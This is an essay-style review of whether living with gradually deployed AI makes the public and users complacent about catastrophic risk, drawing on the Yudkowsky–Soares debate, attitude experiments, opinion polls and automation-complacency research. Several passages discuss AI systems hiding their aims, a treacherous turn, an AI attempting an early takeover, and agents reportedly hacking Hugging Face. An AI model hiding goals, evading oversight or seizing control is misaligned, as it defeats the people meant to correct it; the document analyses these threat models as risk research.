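People who stop worrying about a predicted catastrophe often turn out to be right. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. They point to dangers that people wrongly played down, such as leaded petrol and Chernobyl. In *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, Shariatmadari (2025) responded with predicted catastrophes that never happened, including Malthus's population crisis, the Y2K computer bug and the destruction of humanity by nanotechnology, which Yudkowsky himself had said would come "no later than 2010".

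Y2K is an awkward example because programmers spent years repairing software beforehand, which may be part of the reason so little went wrong. Shariatmadari also grants that someone who repeatedly predicts doom can still be right. A bad record is a good reason to distrust a forecaster's intuition, but it matters much less when the forecaster gives an argument that other people can check.

A more serious objection is that people could use an untestable threshold to justify any fear. Danaher (2015), in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, compares Bostrom to philosophers who defend belief in God by saying that seemingly pointless suffering may serve a purpose beyond human understanding. Bostrom similarly holds that seemingly harmless behaviour may serve an AI's hidden purposes. If an AI can also hide how clever it is, a dangerous one may already exist, and Google's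 self-driving car could be one. Danaher likens this to David Hume's point that past sunrises can't prove that the sun will rise tomorrow. Hume was correct in a sense, but everyone rightly ignores his point in daily life.

Danaher also saw that the argument could support the opposite conclusion. If a treacherous turn is a serious possibility, perhaps people should be even more frightened than Bostrom is and shut down AI research altogether.

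The comparison with Hume seems too harsh. Bostrom gives a specific reason why an AI might behave differently tomorrow, which is that it could now get away with it, and nobody has a similar reason to expect the sun to change. His reason applies only to systems that have their own goals and can plan around the people watching them, so it doesn't support fears about new technology in general. Researchers can also look for evidence of such goals and plans.

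In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), a conversation between the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan, the two arrived at a more practical version of the same dispute. Narayanan said that if danger can arrive without any continuous build-up, the argument for costly precautions has the same structure as a warning that "aliens might land here tomorrow". He wanted people who call for intervention to name something others could measure.

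Cotra proposed using internal trials, surveys and logs to track how far AI companies defer to their own systems. She suggested that it would be significant if AI were leading teams and moving large sums of money. Narayanan, otherwise her opponent, said such evidence would substantially change his views. He strongly supported collecting the information, partly because doing so would make change less sudden for outsiders. Cotra's proposal came from a worry that companies might use AI mostly to build better AI, in which case the public could have years of uneventful experience with the wrong systems.

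### Would a threshold give any notice?

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, is one of several researchers who accept that AI could eventually become catastrophically dangerous but expect smaller failures first. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI development to climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings a larger reward, but the top one, which nobody can see, explodes and kills everyone. Barak replied in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) that experience with AI so far doesn't suggest such a ladder. That experience is weak evidence on its own, because the lower rungs would feel the same whether or not the top one explodes.

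Barak's better argument is that the earlier, less capable models wouldn't all be harmless. If AI models were developing a tendency to pursue their own aims in secret, he would expect it to change gradually from one generation to the next. To go unnoticed, each generation would have to hide it perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks, which he finds very unlikely. He expects people to see increasingly large failures well before one that could kill everyone.

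If Barak is right, a clean record becomes much more informative. Suppose there is a 90% chance that clear smaller failures would precede a threshold, if one exists, and 100 deployments have produced none. The probability of a threshold then falls to 8%, from 47% in the earlier calculation, and the probability that AI is always safe rises to 81%. If people do see such failures, they have evidence for a threshold even before any disaster. Barak concedes, though, that people might "explain away" the failures and so miss many chances to act, which is close to what Alexander fears.

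Precursors could also stop appearing. One commenter on Barak's post supposes that AI systems learn to hide their aims reliably at a much lower level of capability than they need to take over. Between those two levels, observers would see nothing wrong, and anything they had learned from systems that hid their aims less well might no longer apply. Another commenter mentions that an AI that expects more powerful systems to come after it might attempt a takeover early, with only a 10% chance of success. This possibility favours Barak because the attempt would give people a warning.

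Smooth technical progress doesn't guarantee plenty of time to prepare. *AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress*, a LessWrong post, uses an example from Andy Jones of Anthropic. Chess programs improved by about 50 rating points a year for 40 years. In 2000 a grandmaster could expect to win 90% of games against a computer, and ten years later would lose 90%. These round figures don't quite fit together, since the standard rating formula implies that a reversal this large would take about 15 years at 50 points a year. Still, most of the change in who won happened in a small part of those 40 years.

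However, chess supports Barak's argument better than the post suggests. Grandmasters lost a few games, then half, then nearly all, and had years to notice. The change was also harmless, because a player who loses can play again the next day. The post also describes a faster change, in which AI coding tools went from somewhat useful in February 2025 to revolutionary that November. Nine months may be enough for a software company to adapt, but few legislatures could pass a law in that time.

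### If only the endpoint matters

Yudkowsky and Soares think the speed of AI development makes little difference to the outcome. On their book's website, they answer the question *What if AI is developed only slowly, and it slowly integrates with society?* They say this would very likely be catastrophic too, because their predictions are "about endpoints, not pathways". AI might become truly dangerous in six months, or researchers might wait six years for some crucial insight and need another six to develop it. Either way, they argue, AI would keep improving after people could no longer keep up, and would gain more and more power. Once some group of AIs could take the planet's resources for themselves, the future would depend on whether those AIs cared about people.

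They think gradual experience can't remove this danger because the test that matters comes too late. In supplementary material that a commenter quotes below Barak's post, they imagine making a co-worker called Bob the dictator of a country. Making him the mock dictator of a town first would be a poor test, because the townspeople could still beat him up. In the same way, researchers can test only AIs that can't take over, and must then rely on the results for AIs that can. Moving from one to the other in small steps doesn't remove the difference.

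Barak answered that there would be many Bobs, some of whom would run a real town and then a province before any of them ran a country, and all of them would have to seem perfectly helpful throughout. Another commenter pointed out that two situations can differ without the difference affecting the result, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this difference would matter because an AI that could win has an incentive to try. Their argument shows only that lessons from weaker systems might fail.

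Clara Collier, the editor of *Asterisk* magazine, makes much the same complaint in a comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED*. She doesn't think gradual progress ensures safety, and she would agree that building superintelligence carries an unacceptably high chance of killing everyone. But Yudkowsky and Soares set out to show that no current plan can work, and she thinks they fail. The philosopher Will MacAskill also disagrees with them. In the comments on *A reply to MacAskill on “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, he argues that the timing of a rapid, self-reinforcing increase in AI capabilities matters much less than how it happens and how people govern it.

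Even if the endpoint argument is correct, the path of AI development could affect whether anyone reaches the endpoint. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the race to superintelligence, which is unlikely unless officials and voters are alarmed while AI is still weak enough to control. In *Will there be warning shots?*, they advise people to act on existing warnings instead of waiting for a clearer one. A long run of harmless, useful releases would make that advice harder to follow.

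## Does using AI change how dangerous people think it is?

If harmless, useful releases make people less careful, the change should start with individuals who try a chatbot, find it helpful, and come to see AI as less of a threat. Researchers can test this by giving an AI system to some people and not to others, or by asking people how dangerous they think AI is before and after they start using it. Few studies have done this, and most of them used AI that is now over three years old.

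### Half an hour with a chatbot

One of the best tests is *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024), an experiment run in Britain in July 2023 with 1,041 working-age adults who had ChatGPT accounts. Participants had three tasks: improve an email about a workplace dispute, judge the persuasiveness of two opposing texts, and answer questions about a complicated passage. The researchers encouraged 504 people, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to. The whole survey typically took 28 minutes. Because the groups were assigned at random, they should have been alike in other ways, so a clear difference in their later answers probably came from using ChatGPT.

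The people who used ChatGPT were 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to agree that AI poses a serious threat to humanity, or that the government should limit some forms of it. That is 35 to 50 people in a group of 504. They were also 5 to 8 points more likely to think that AI would benefit people like them, or that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. The researchers had expected using ChatGPT to make people more negative about AI and more afraid for their jobs. On average, fears about jobs didn't change.

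This experience seems to give people little reason to change their minds about the threat to humanity. Editing an email with ChatGPT can teach someone that it writes well, but has little bearing on whether AI could become catastrophically dangerous. It seems more likely that a useful half-hour made people feel better about AI in general, including aspects they had learned nothing about. Some participants may have sensibly relaxed because they had imagined something much more sinister, but everyone already had an account (although 23% said they never used it), and the researchers had chosen tasks that would show off what ChatGPT could do.

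This would be a mild version of what the critics fear. But participants answered the questions straight after the tasks, so the change may have faded within days. The ChatGPT users also became more supportive of government-funded retraining, so they felt less threatened by AI but were more willing to prepare for at least one of its effects.

*First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments* (Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues, 2025) found a narrower effect. The experiment took place in April 2023, when many people had little or no experience of chatbots. Some of the 220 participants had a short conversation with a chatbot running on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, and the rest did not. The conversation made people less afraid of that chatbot and gave them a more critical, realistic view of its abilities. It also made them less afraid of AI in familiar, concrete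 uses such as medicine, but had little effect on their fear of it in more abstract or speculative uses.

These people changed their minds about what they had encountered and mostly kept their opinions about what they hadn't, which seems to be roughly what a well-calibrated person should do. Lee and See would call this specificity.

The two experiments may conflict less than they appear to, because the second was much smaller. If Schmidt and colleagues had 110 people in each group, and half of people would normally agree that AI threatens humanity, their experiment would have had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a ten-point drop in agreement. Using a question with a range of answers would improve the odds somewhat, but a study this size could still easily miss an effect as large as the one in Britain.

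*How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* (2026) tested repeated use. Its 52 participants, at a university in Singapore, spent five evenings chatting with OpenAI's GPT-4o as if it were a friend and five evenings writing a journal. Their general attitudes to AI were much the same after chatting as after journaling, but they saw AI as more empathetic and lifelike after chatting. The researchers didn't measure attitudes at the start. They also required only five minutes of conversation an evening, so a participant could have spent less time with AI over all five evenings than the British participants did in one sitting.

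### Experience compared with argument

People also encounter AI when it makes decisions about them. In a field experiment that began in February 2023, researchers hired American workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and just over 1,500 of them completed the final survey. Each worker could get one of two jobs, one paying $3 and the other $1. The researchers told some workers that an algorithm had decided which job they would get, and told others that a named member of staff had. Both jobs actually involved the same work.

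Having an algorithm as a boss made people less satisfied with their assignment and reduced the effort they put into it. But several days later, these workers were no more or less willing than others to let algorithms make public decisions, such as where to send police patrols or whether to grant parole. This was true even of those who believed the algorithm had turned them down for the better-paid job.

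Reading experts' comments about AI did change the workers' views. Each worker was hired to rate eight comments, and was randomly assigned a set that mostly praised AI, mostly criticised it, or was entirely about fashion. Four to seven days later, the workers answered a survey that seemed to come from a different employer. One question asked whether AI should decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building. Compared with the fashion group, support was 12 points higher among those who had read about AI's benefits and 8 points lower among those who had read about its risks. Praise for AI persuaded even people who were initially sceptical. Neither kind of comment much changed opinions about using AI in parole decisions, where opposition was already strong.

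This was a rare direct comparison of experience with argument, and argument had more effect. But the experience was quite limited. Seeing an algorithm allocate a single job told the workers little about how well algorithms would run a parole system, so they had good reason not to generalise from it.

Several other studies have tested how people respond to arguments about catastrophe in particular. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments conducted in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw five news headlines about AI as an existential risk. On a five-point scale, they rated AI's ability to cause a catastrophe about a quarter of a point higher than people who saw no headlines. The evidence for this effect was weaker on a ten-point scale. Participants in every group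 still thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms, such as misinformation and job losses, than a catastrophe.

Reading longer texts also changes some beliefs about AI. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 people excerpts from three articles on catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards, these readers were more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. The data were about 147,000 times more likely if opinions about AI's effect on society had changed than if they hadn't, which is very strong evidence of a change but doesn't measure its size. It was unclear whether the readers had become more worried about humans losing control of AI, and the comparison is rough because the researchers asked different questions about control before and after the reading.

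The most direct evidence on beliefs about future AI comes from a survey of an audience at Harvard, reported in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026). In March 2026, Nate Soares of MIRI spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then led a 35-minute discussion that included counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Before and after the event, Kestin and Soares asked attendees for the probability that future AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe and permanent, assuming that AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. Of about 180 attendees, 89 answered both times.

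Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (54) didn't change their answer, while 29 gave a higher one and 6 gave a lower one. The average could still rise by six points because people chose from seven broad ranges, and a move to the next range in the middle of the scale counted as 20 points.

People who knew less about the subject changed their minds more. The average estimate rose by 12 points among those who had heard a little about the arguments, but by only 3 points among those who had heard a great deal. Of the ten people who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a similar result for AI experts. Their concern rose only slightly after they read material on AI safety, and the evidence for that rise was inconclusive.

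The Harvard survey is weak evidence about the wider public. It had no control group, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Their average estimate was already about 50% before the talk, whereas the median answer to a similar question in a 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5%. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the study, and people who have just heard a warning may feel some pressure to agree with it, even in an anonymous poll. Newcomers may have changed more only because they hadn't settled on a view, and an equally good speaker might have moved them just as far in the other direction.

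Even so, the experiments with control groups show that arguments can change what people think about AI's dangers. This is unsurprising, because an article about catastrophe discusses the danger directly, while people using a chatbot are mostly focused on their own tasks. Ordinary use may therefore do less than critics fear to make people careless about advanced AI, and less than supporters hope to teach them about it. News coverage of each release could matter more than the release itself.

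People who change their beliefs about a risk don't always support action on it. Haslberger and colleagues cite earlier experiments on automation by Zhang, in which information about the risks changed what people believed but not which policies they wanted.

### Why do regular users see less risk?

Surveys often find that people who use AI more worry about it less. In *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025) surveyed 1,330 American adults in May 2024 about possible outcomes of AI, including robot carers, conscious machines, and realistic photos and audio clips that spread false information to influence an election. Greater use of tools such as ChatGPT was associated with 0.26 points less concern on a seven-point scale, after controlling for gender, education, trust in science and other factors. It was also associated with 0.86 points more support for developing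 AI further. The difference in support was much larger than the difference in concern, so many users may have wanted development to continue despite their worries.

Whether people with more experience of AI see more or less risk in it depends on the kind of experience. *Public perceptions of AI-driven decision-making in healthcare* (Westerbeek, de León and van Weert, 2026), a Dutch survey of 3,915 people, found that those who asked chatbots about their health more often saw less risk in automated medical decisions. But people who were more familiar with AI in general, including deepfakes and algorithms, saw slightly more risk, though they also expected automated decisions to be more helpful. A survey of Danish firms also found mixed results. More experienced firms were more likely both to oppose AI regulation and to express concern about AI.

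None of these surveys can show that using AI reduces concern, because people who already like AI are more likely to use it. A Danish study shows how misleading the correlation can be. In *Changes in public perception of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Isaksen, Schaarup and colleagues (2025) asked 5,899 people in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT launched, whether the benefits of AI in healthcare outweigh its risks. They asked the same people again in 2024, when 1,195 of them had used ChatGPT.

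| View of AI in healthcare | Later users, 2022 | Same people, 2024 | Non-users, 2022 | Same people, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly benefits | 61.5% | 55.7% | 35.1% | 29.3% |
| Benefits and risks equal | 16.9% | 19.9% | 18.7% | 19.0% |
| Mainly risks | 2.7% | 7.2% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Don't know | 18.9% | 17.2% | 42.7% | 45.1% |

In 2024, ChatGPT users were 26 points more likely than non-users to see mainly benefits. The difference between the same two groups was also 26 points in 2022, before any of them could have used ChatGPT, so the 2024 difference alone doesn't show that using it made people more positive.

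Isaksen and colleagues compare people who started with the same opinion and reach a more favourable conclusion about the effect of ChatGPT. Among people who were unsure in 2022, 29% of those who went on to use ChatGPT saw mainly benefits by 2024, compared with 14% of those who didn't. After adjustment for age, sex, education and diabetes, users had about three times non-users' odds of making this change rather than staying unsure. Users who already had an opinion were also less likely to become unsure.

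This comparison doesn't fully solve the problem. People who were unsure in 2022 but later tried ChatGPT may have shared the interest in technology that made most other future users positive. They could have become more positive about AI even without using ChatGPT. Isaksen and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule out other influences, such as news reports or other AI tools.

The table also counts against the idea that using AI steadily reassures people. The proportion of users who saw mainly risks rose by 4.5 percentage points over the two years, compared with 3.1 among non-users. ChatGPT users seem more likely to have a definite opinion about AI in healthcare, but not always a favourable one. The participants were 65 on average and about half had diabetes, so younger or healthier people might have reacted differently. Few of the users had much experience with ChatGPT, as only 13% said they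 used it often.

### The missing experiment

These studies mostly measure what people think of present AI after a brief encounter with it, but the debate over gradual deployment is about whether years of living with weaker systems change people's beliefs about much stronger ones. The British experiment comes closest because it included a question about AI as a threat to humanity, but the question didn't specify present or future AI. A participant thinking of the ChatGPT of 2023 could disagree that AI is a threat and still expect it to be extremely dangerous in 2035. The Harvard survey covered future AI, but its respondents didn't use any AI as part of the study.

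The models have also changed a great deal. The University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025) reports that Haslberger and colleagues think their results reflect conditions in mid-2023, when few workplaces had adopted AI tools. They think people may feel more at risk of losing their jobs as AI becomes more powerful. An AI agent that works on its own for hours might impress or alarm people more than a chatbot that tidies up an email.

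Even long use might not teach people about the dangers that matter most. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) showed 960 Americans scenarios in which a fictional chatbot went wrong. Participants knew about failures visible in a chatbot's answers, such as invented facts, but were often unaware of failures that begin earlier, such as a developer's misuse of data. A person could likewise use AI daily for years and see no evidence that a model has a hidden goal or a dangerous ability nobody has asked it to use.

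Haslberger's *How Do People Reason about Social Protection in the Age of AI?* describes a larger experiment, with 3,000 people in the United States and 3,000 in Germany, that compares sources of opinion more directly. Some participants watch experts predict AI's economic effects, while others watch a simulated encounter with AI as a co-worker or competitor. Both kinds of video come in positive and negative versions, which would help separate the effect of meeting AI from the effect of having a good experience with it. But watching a video is different from using AI for months, and the experiment concerns social policy rather than catastrophic risk.

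A better test would recruit people who have never used an AI agent, who are still easy to find. Researchers would randomly assign a third of them to get free access to a good agent for a year and help using it for their own work. Another third would get no agent but regularly read balanced reports on the evidence about advanced AI. The rest would get access only after the year ended. Developers would probably upgrade the agent several times during the year, so the first group would experience gradual deployment on a small scale.

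Everyone would estimate three things at the start, at several points during the year, and again a year later: how often an agent like this makes serious mistakes, how likely today's AI is to cause a disaster, and how likely far more capable AI is to cause one in the next ten years. If the people with agents became less worried only about the agents, they would be applying their experience only to the kind of system they had used. If all three estimates fell together, familiarity with one system would be affecting their beliefs about very different ones.

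The experiment would also need to test whether the calmer people were right. The researchers could measure the agent's error rate and compare it with each person's guess. Before each upgrade, they could also ask participants to predict how often the new version would fail at a set of tasks, including some where failure would have serious consequences, and check the predictions afterwards. If experienced users predicted these failures more accurately than everyone else, they would have learned something useful about the next system. If they consistently predicted too few failures, and underestimated by more than the inexperienced groups did, experience would have made them complacent. Nobody can check predictions about catastrophe this way, but if people are overconfident about the next version, there is little reason to trust their predictions about a version ten upgrades later.

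Such an experiment would need about 1,600 people in each group, or 4,700 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point difference in answers to a yes-or-no question. The researchers could use fewer people if they took each person's starting opinion into account. They would also have to accept that some people in the other two groups would start using agents anyway.

The experiment would still measure only the effect of a person's own use. People without an agent would read the same news as everyone else, work with colleagues who use AI, and live through the same years without a disaster. If this made the whole country more relaxed about AI, the experiment would miss the shift because the groups would change together.

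## Has public concern fallen as AI use has spread?

In the United States, public concern about AI has not fallen as use has spread. In polls that repeat the same question, some of which go back to 2021, concern rose sharply in 2023 and has mostly stayed high since, while the share of people using ChatGPT has more than doubled. If years of mostly harmless releases had made the country as a whole less wary, these polls should have shown concern falling.

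### The same question, six times

Pew Research Center (2026) has asked American adults six times whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The latest survey, in June 2026, had 3,488 respondents and a margin of error of 1.8 points. Pew also asks adults whether they use ChatGPT. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest answers, from 5,119 adults surveyed in February.

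| Year | More concerned than excited | Ages 18–29 only | Ages 50–64 only | Have used ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 31% | 41% | – |
| 2022 | 38% | 29% | 43% | – |
| 2023 | 52% | 42% | 59% | 18% |
| 2024 | 51% | 39% | 56% | 23% |
| 2025 | 50% | 47% | 52% | 34% |
| 2026 | 52% | 55% | 47% | 44% |

Pew changed the wording of both questions slightly. In 2021 it asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and defined them first, and in 2026 it asked about ChatGPT alongside other chatbots. Neither change can explain the jump in concern, which came between two surveys with identical wording.

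The timing suggests that people's own use of AI was not the main cause of their concern. Concern rose by 14 points between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, when fewer than one adult in five had tried ChatGPT. It then barely changed for three years as millions more people started using AI.

*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) shows that concern moved in opposite directions among different age groups while the total held steady. Since 2023, concern has fallen by 12 points among people aged 50 to 64, as critics of gradual deployment would predict, but risen by 13 points among adults under 30. Younger people also use AI more, with 57% of adults under 50 using ChatGPT compared with 28% of older adults. If familiarity reliably reduced concern, it should have fallen among younger people first.

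Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), which reports on a survey series run with Bentley University, shows the clearest fall in concern. The share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, but was back at 39% in May 2026, when Gallup surveyed 3,270 adults. In 2025, it would have been reasonable to conclude that the public was getting used to AI. We can't tell whether people had grown complacent by then or had sensibly revised an early fear.

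AI use and concern about AI have risen together. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone survey of 1,397 adults in March, 27% said they had never used AI tools, down from 33% in April 2025. Over the same period, the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. Much of this increase may have come from people who previously had no opinion, since the share with no opinion fell by seven points and the share expecting more good than harm fell by only four.

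The wording of a question has a large effect on how worried people seem. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five recent random-sample surveys of Americans and finds more negative than positive views in all of them. Only 9% of people choose the positive answer in the Pew and Gallup surveys, which offer a middle answer, compared with 34% in the Quinnipiac survey, which does not. In a fourth survey, which Ipsos conducted with 2,545 adults in October 2026, 17% called AI extremely bad for society and 2% extremely good.

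Comparing different polls is therefore a poor way to measure a trend. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of Americans held that view in September and 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. The figures come from a survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. Pew's figure for "too quickly" in February was 63%. But Pew also let people say they weren't sure, and 16% did, so the similar results don't show that opinion hadn't changed.

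### How users can be calmer while concern rises

Regular users are much less worried than everyone else. YouGov (2026) asked Americans in March about AI's likely effects on society.

| Experience with AI | Share of adults | Expect negative effects | Expect positive effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use it regularly | 22% | 26% | 39% |
| Have used it, but not regularly | 43% | 51% | 14% |
| Have only seen others use it | 17% | 62% | 4% |
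| Neither | 14% | 60% | 2% |

YouGov's respondents sign themselves up, a method Roser avoided because it can produce very biased results, so the exact figures may be somewhat inaccurate. But the differences are large. If opinions in each row stayed fixed, concern would fall as people moved up the table. Overall concern has instead held steady or risen, so people in at least some rows must have become more worried.

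An example with invented figures shows how this can happen.

| Invented figures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the public who use AI | 20% | 60% |
| Concern among users | 30% | 50% |
| Concern among non-users | 40% | 65% |
| Concern among everyone | 38% | 56% |

At first, concerned users make up 6% of the public (30% of the 20% who use AI) and concerned non-users make up 32%, for a total of 38%. Later, the two groups make up 30% and 26%, for a total of 56%. Overall concern rises by 18 points, even though users are less concerned than non-users both times and the gap between them grows.

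These figures don't show whether using AI made people less concerned. If the new users would otherwise have been as worried as the people who never started, public concern would have reached 62% without the spread of AI use, so use kept it six points lower. But if the new users were less worried to begin with, like the Danish ChatGPT users, concern might have been 56% even if none of them had started using AI.

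Knowing about AI may also have a different effect from using it. In Quinnipiac's March survey, 50% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. The first group was also far more likely to be excited about AI (44% against 12%). People who follow a technology closely can evidently become both more hopeful and more worried, which a single scale from positive to negative would not show.

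### What else changes people's answers?

Fear that AI will reduce jobs has grown quickly. In Quinnipiac's surveys, the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. In Pew's, the share who expect fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose less, from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. Fear for jobs could explain why young adults, many of them looking for their first job, have become more worried despite using AI so much. If so, rising concern is weak evidence that people are paying attention to the dangers of far more capable systems.

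Concern also differs by party. In September, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Gottfried and colleagues found that Democrats had become more sceptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI, a reversal of the earlier pattern. Some of these answers probably reflect what people think of President Trump. In the AP-NORC poll, only 31% of adults approved of his handling of AI.

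In September, Quinnipiac asked Americans, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" According to Quinnipiac University Poll's second 2026 report under the same title, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. This is the most striking recent result, but news coverage may have influenced it, since the poll followed a series of warnings about rogue AI agents. It is also one of the few poll questions about future AI. However, people can be somewhat concerned that something could potentially happen while thinking it very unlikely, and a single result can't show whether such fears are growing.

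The same survey suggests that alarming news may not change every kind of concern. It found that 53% of people expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, almost the same share as in March, even though OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face in July, between the two surveys. This is a reasonable response if people thought the incident had little to do with their daily lives. When Quinnipiac asked them to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own.

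### Outside the United States

The American trend may not hold elsewhere. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of American and British polls, found mixed evidence on whether people were becoming more positive or more negative. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that concern is lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew has surveyed. Positive feelings about AI were more common than negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup studied (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*).

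Gallup also found that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to be more fearful about the future. Gallup calls this the "Paradox of the Worried West" (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*).

This result and YouGov's can both be true, though they seem to conflict. Regular users can be less worried than other people in every country, even if the countries with the most users are the most worried overall. The comparison between countries also doesn't show that using AI makes people afraid, since wealthy countries differ from poorer ones in many other ways, such as how much office work their people could lose.

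### From novelty to routine at one university

National polls seldom include detailed questions about what people would trust AI to do. *From Novelty to Normalisation* (Gerard, Macleod and colleagues, 2026) reports answers to such questions from surveys of students and staff at Ulster University in Northern Ireland, held each February from 2024 to 2026. The surveys collected 2,023 responses, about two-thirds of them from students. Respondents rated their agreement with each statement on a five-point scale.

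Over those two years, students reported more experience with tools such as ChatGPT and said that their instructors used them more in teaching. Yet between 2025 and 2026, students' belief that AI has value in education fell by about a quarter of a point on the scale. In all three years, hardly anyone trusted AI to mark assignments, and nearly half of respondents strongly disagreed with the idea. They did generally agree that AI writing tools could benefit students. Students had grown more used to AI, but their trust in it still depended on the task, as Lee and See recommend.

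Students also became less interested in instruction on how to use AI, which is harder to interpret. Gerard and colleagues suggest that many had learned enough by experimenting, or found the available training too basic. Students may also have been overconfident. The survey collected only opinions, so it can't show whether experienced students were better at catching a chatbot's mistakes.

The study recruited a new sample each year, so it can measure change across the university but not in individuals. Its results section reports that students' support for restricting AI in coursework rose, but its discussion section reports that it fell.

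### Do people care enough to act?

People can tell a pollster that AI worries them but rarely think about it otherwise. To measure how salient AI is, pollsters can ask an open question and see whether people mention it. Gallup (2026) regularly asks Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. In February, 29% named government or political leadership, 20% immigration, 11% the economy and 8% inflation, according to *Government, immigration top Americans' concerns* (2026). AI was not among these four leading answers, though 63% of Americans told Pew that month that it was advancing too quickly.

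The pattern seems similar worldwide. Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026), which covers 107 countries and areas, found that the economy, work, governance and safety were people's top priorities. These questions may understate interest in AI, since someone who fears losing work to it could answer "jobs".

AI had become more prominent in American politics by the autumn. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that data centres, which house the computers that run AI, featured heavily in major races before the midterm elections. It is less clear whether AI changed how people voted. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Voters who are worried about AI but see no difference between the parties on it have little reason to base their vote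 on it.

A vote against a data centre might also have little to do with advanced AI. In March, Americans opposed building one in their community by 65% to 24%. Among the opponents, 72% gave electricity costs as a reason, 64% water use and 41% noise. These are sensible local objections, and they would be the same if the data centre ran a much more dangerous model.

Concern can still make people more willing to support action. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 American survey and found that people who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support slowing or banning its development, as were people who trusted the government more. By September 2026, 86% of Americans wanted AI companies to be required to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. However, 67% had little or no confidence in the government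 to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. Many people may therefore want rules but not expect them to work.

Worrying about AI also doesn't give people the skills to protect themselves. In Quinnipiac's March survey, 80% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about AI, and 56% were confident they could tell real videos from AI-generated ones. But 28% said they had shared a video and later learned it was AI-generated, a figure that excludes anyone who never found out.

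## Do people check AI agents less as they gain experience with them?

Experienced users let AI agents do more without checking each step. It is harder to tell whether they have grown careless, because the agents have also improved and some users have replaced one kind of checking with another. The clearest evidence of carelessness comes from experiments in which researchers plant errors, so they know how many there are to find.

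### How a reliable machine loses people's attention

Someone who checks a machine's work and finds nothing wrong gains nothing visible for the effort. They check a little less next time, and if nothing goes wrong, the saved effort encourages them to check even less. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe this as a feedback loop that a machine failure can reverse. The loop produces automation complacency, which is reduced monitoring of an automated system that has worked reliably so far. It can run longer when the machine makes fewer mistakes.

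*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people used a flight simulator on a desktop computer for four half-hour sessions. They did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for malfunctions, and had to notice any malfunctions it missed. The share of malfunctions the routine caught was constant for some people, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people with the variable one.

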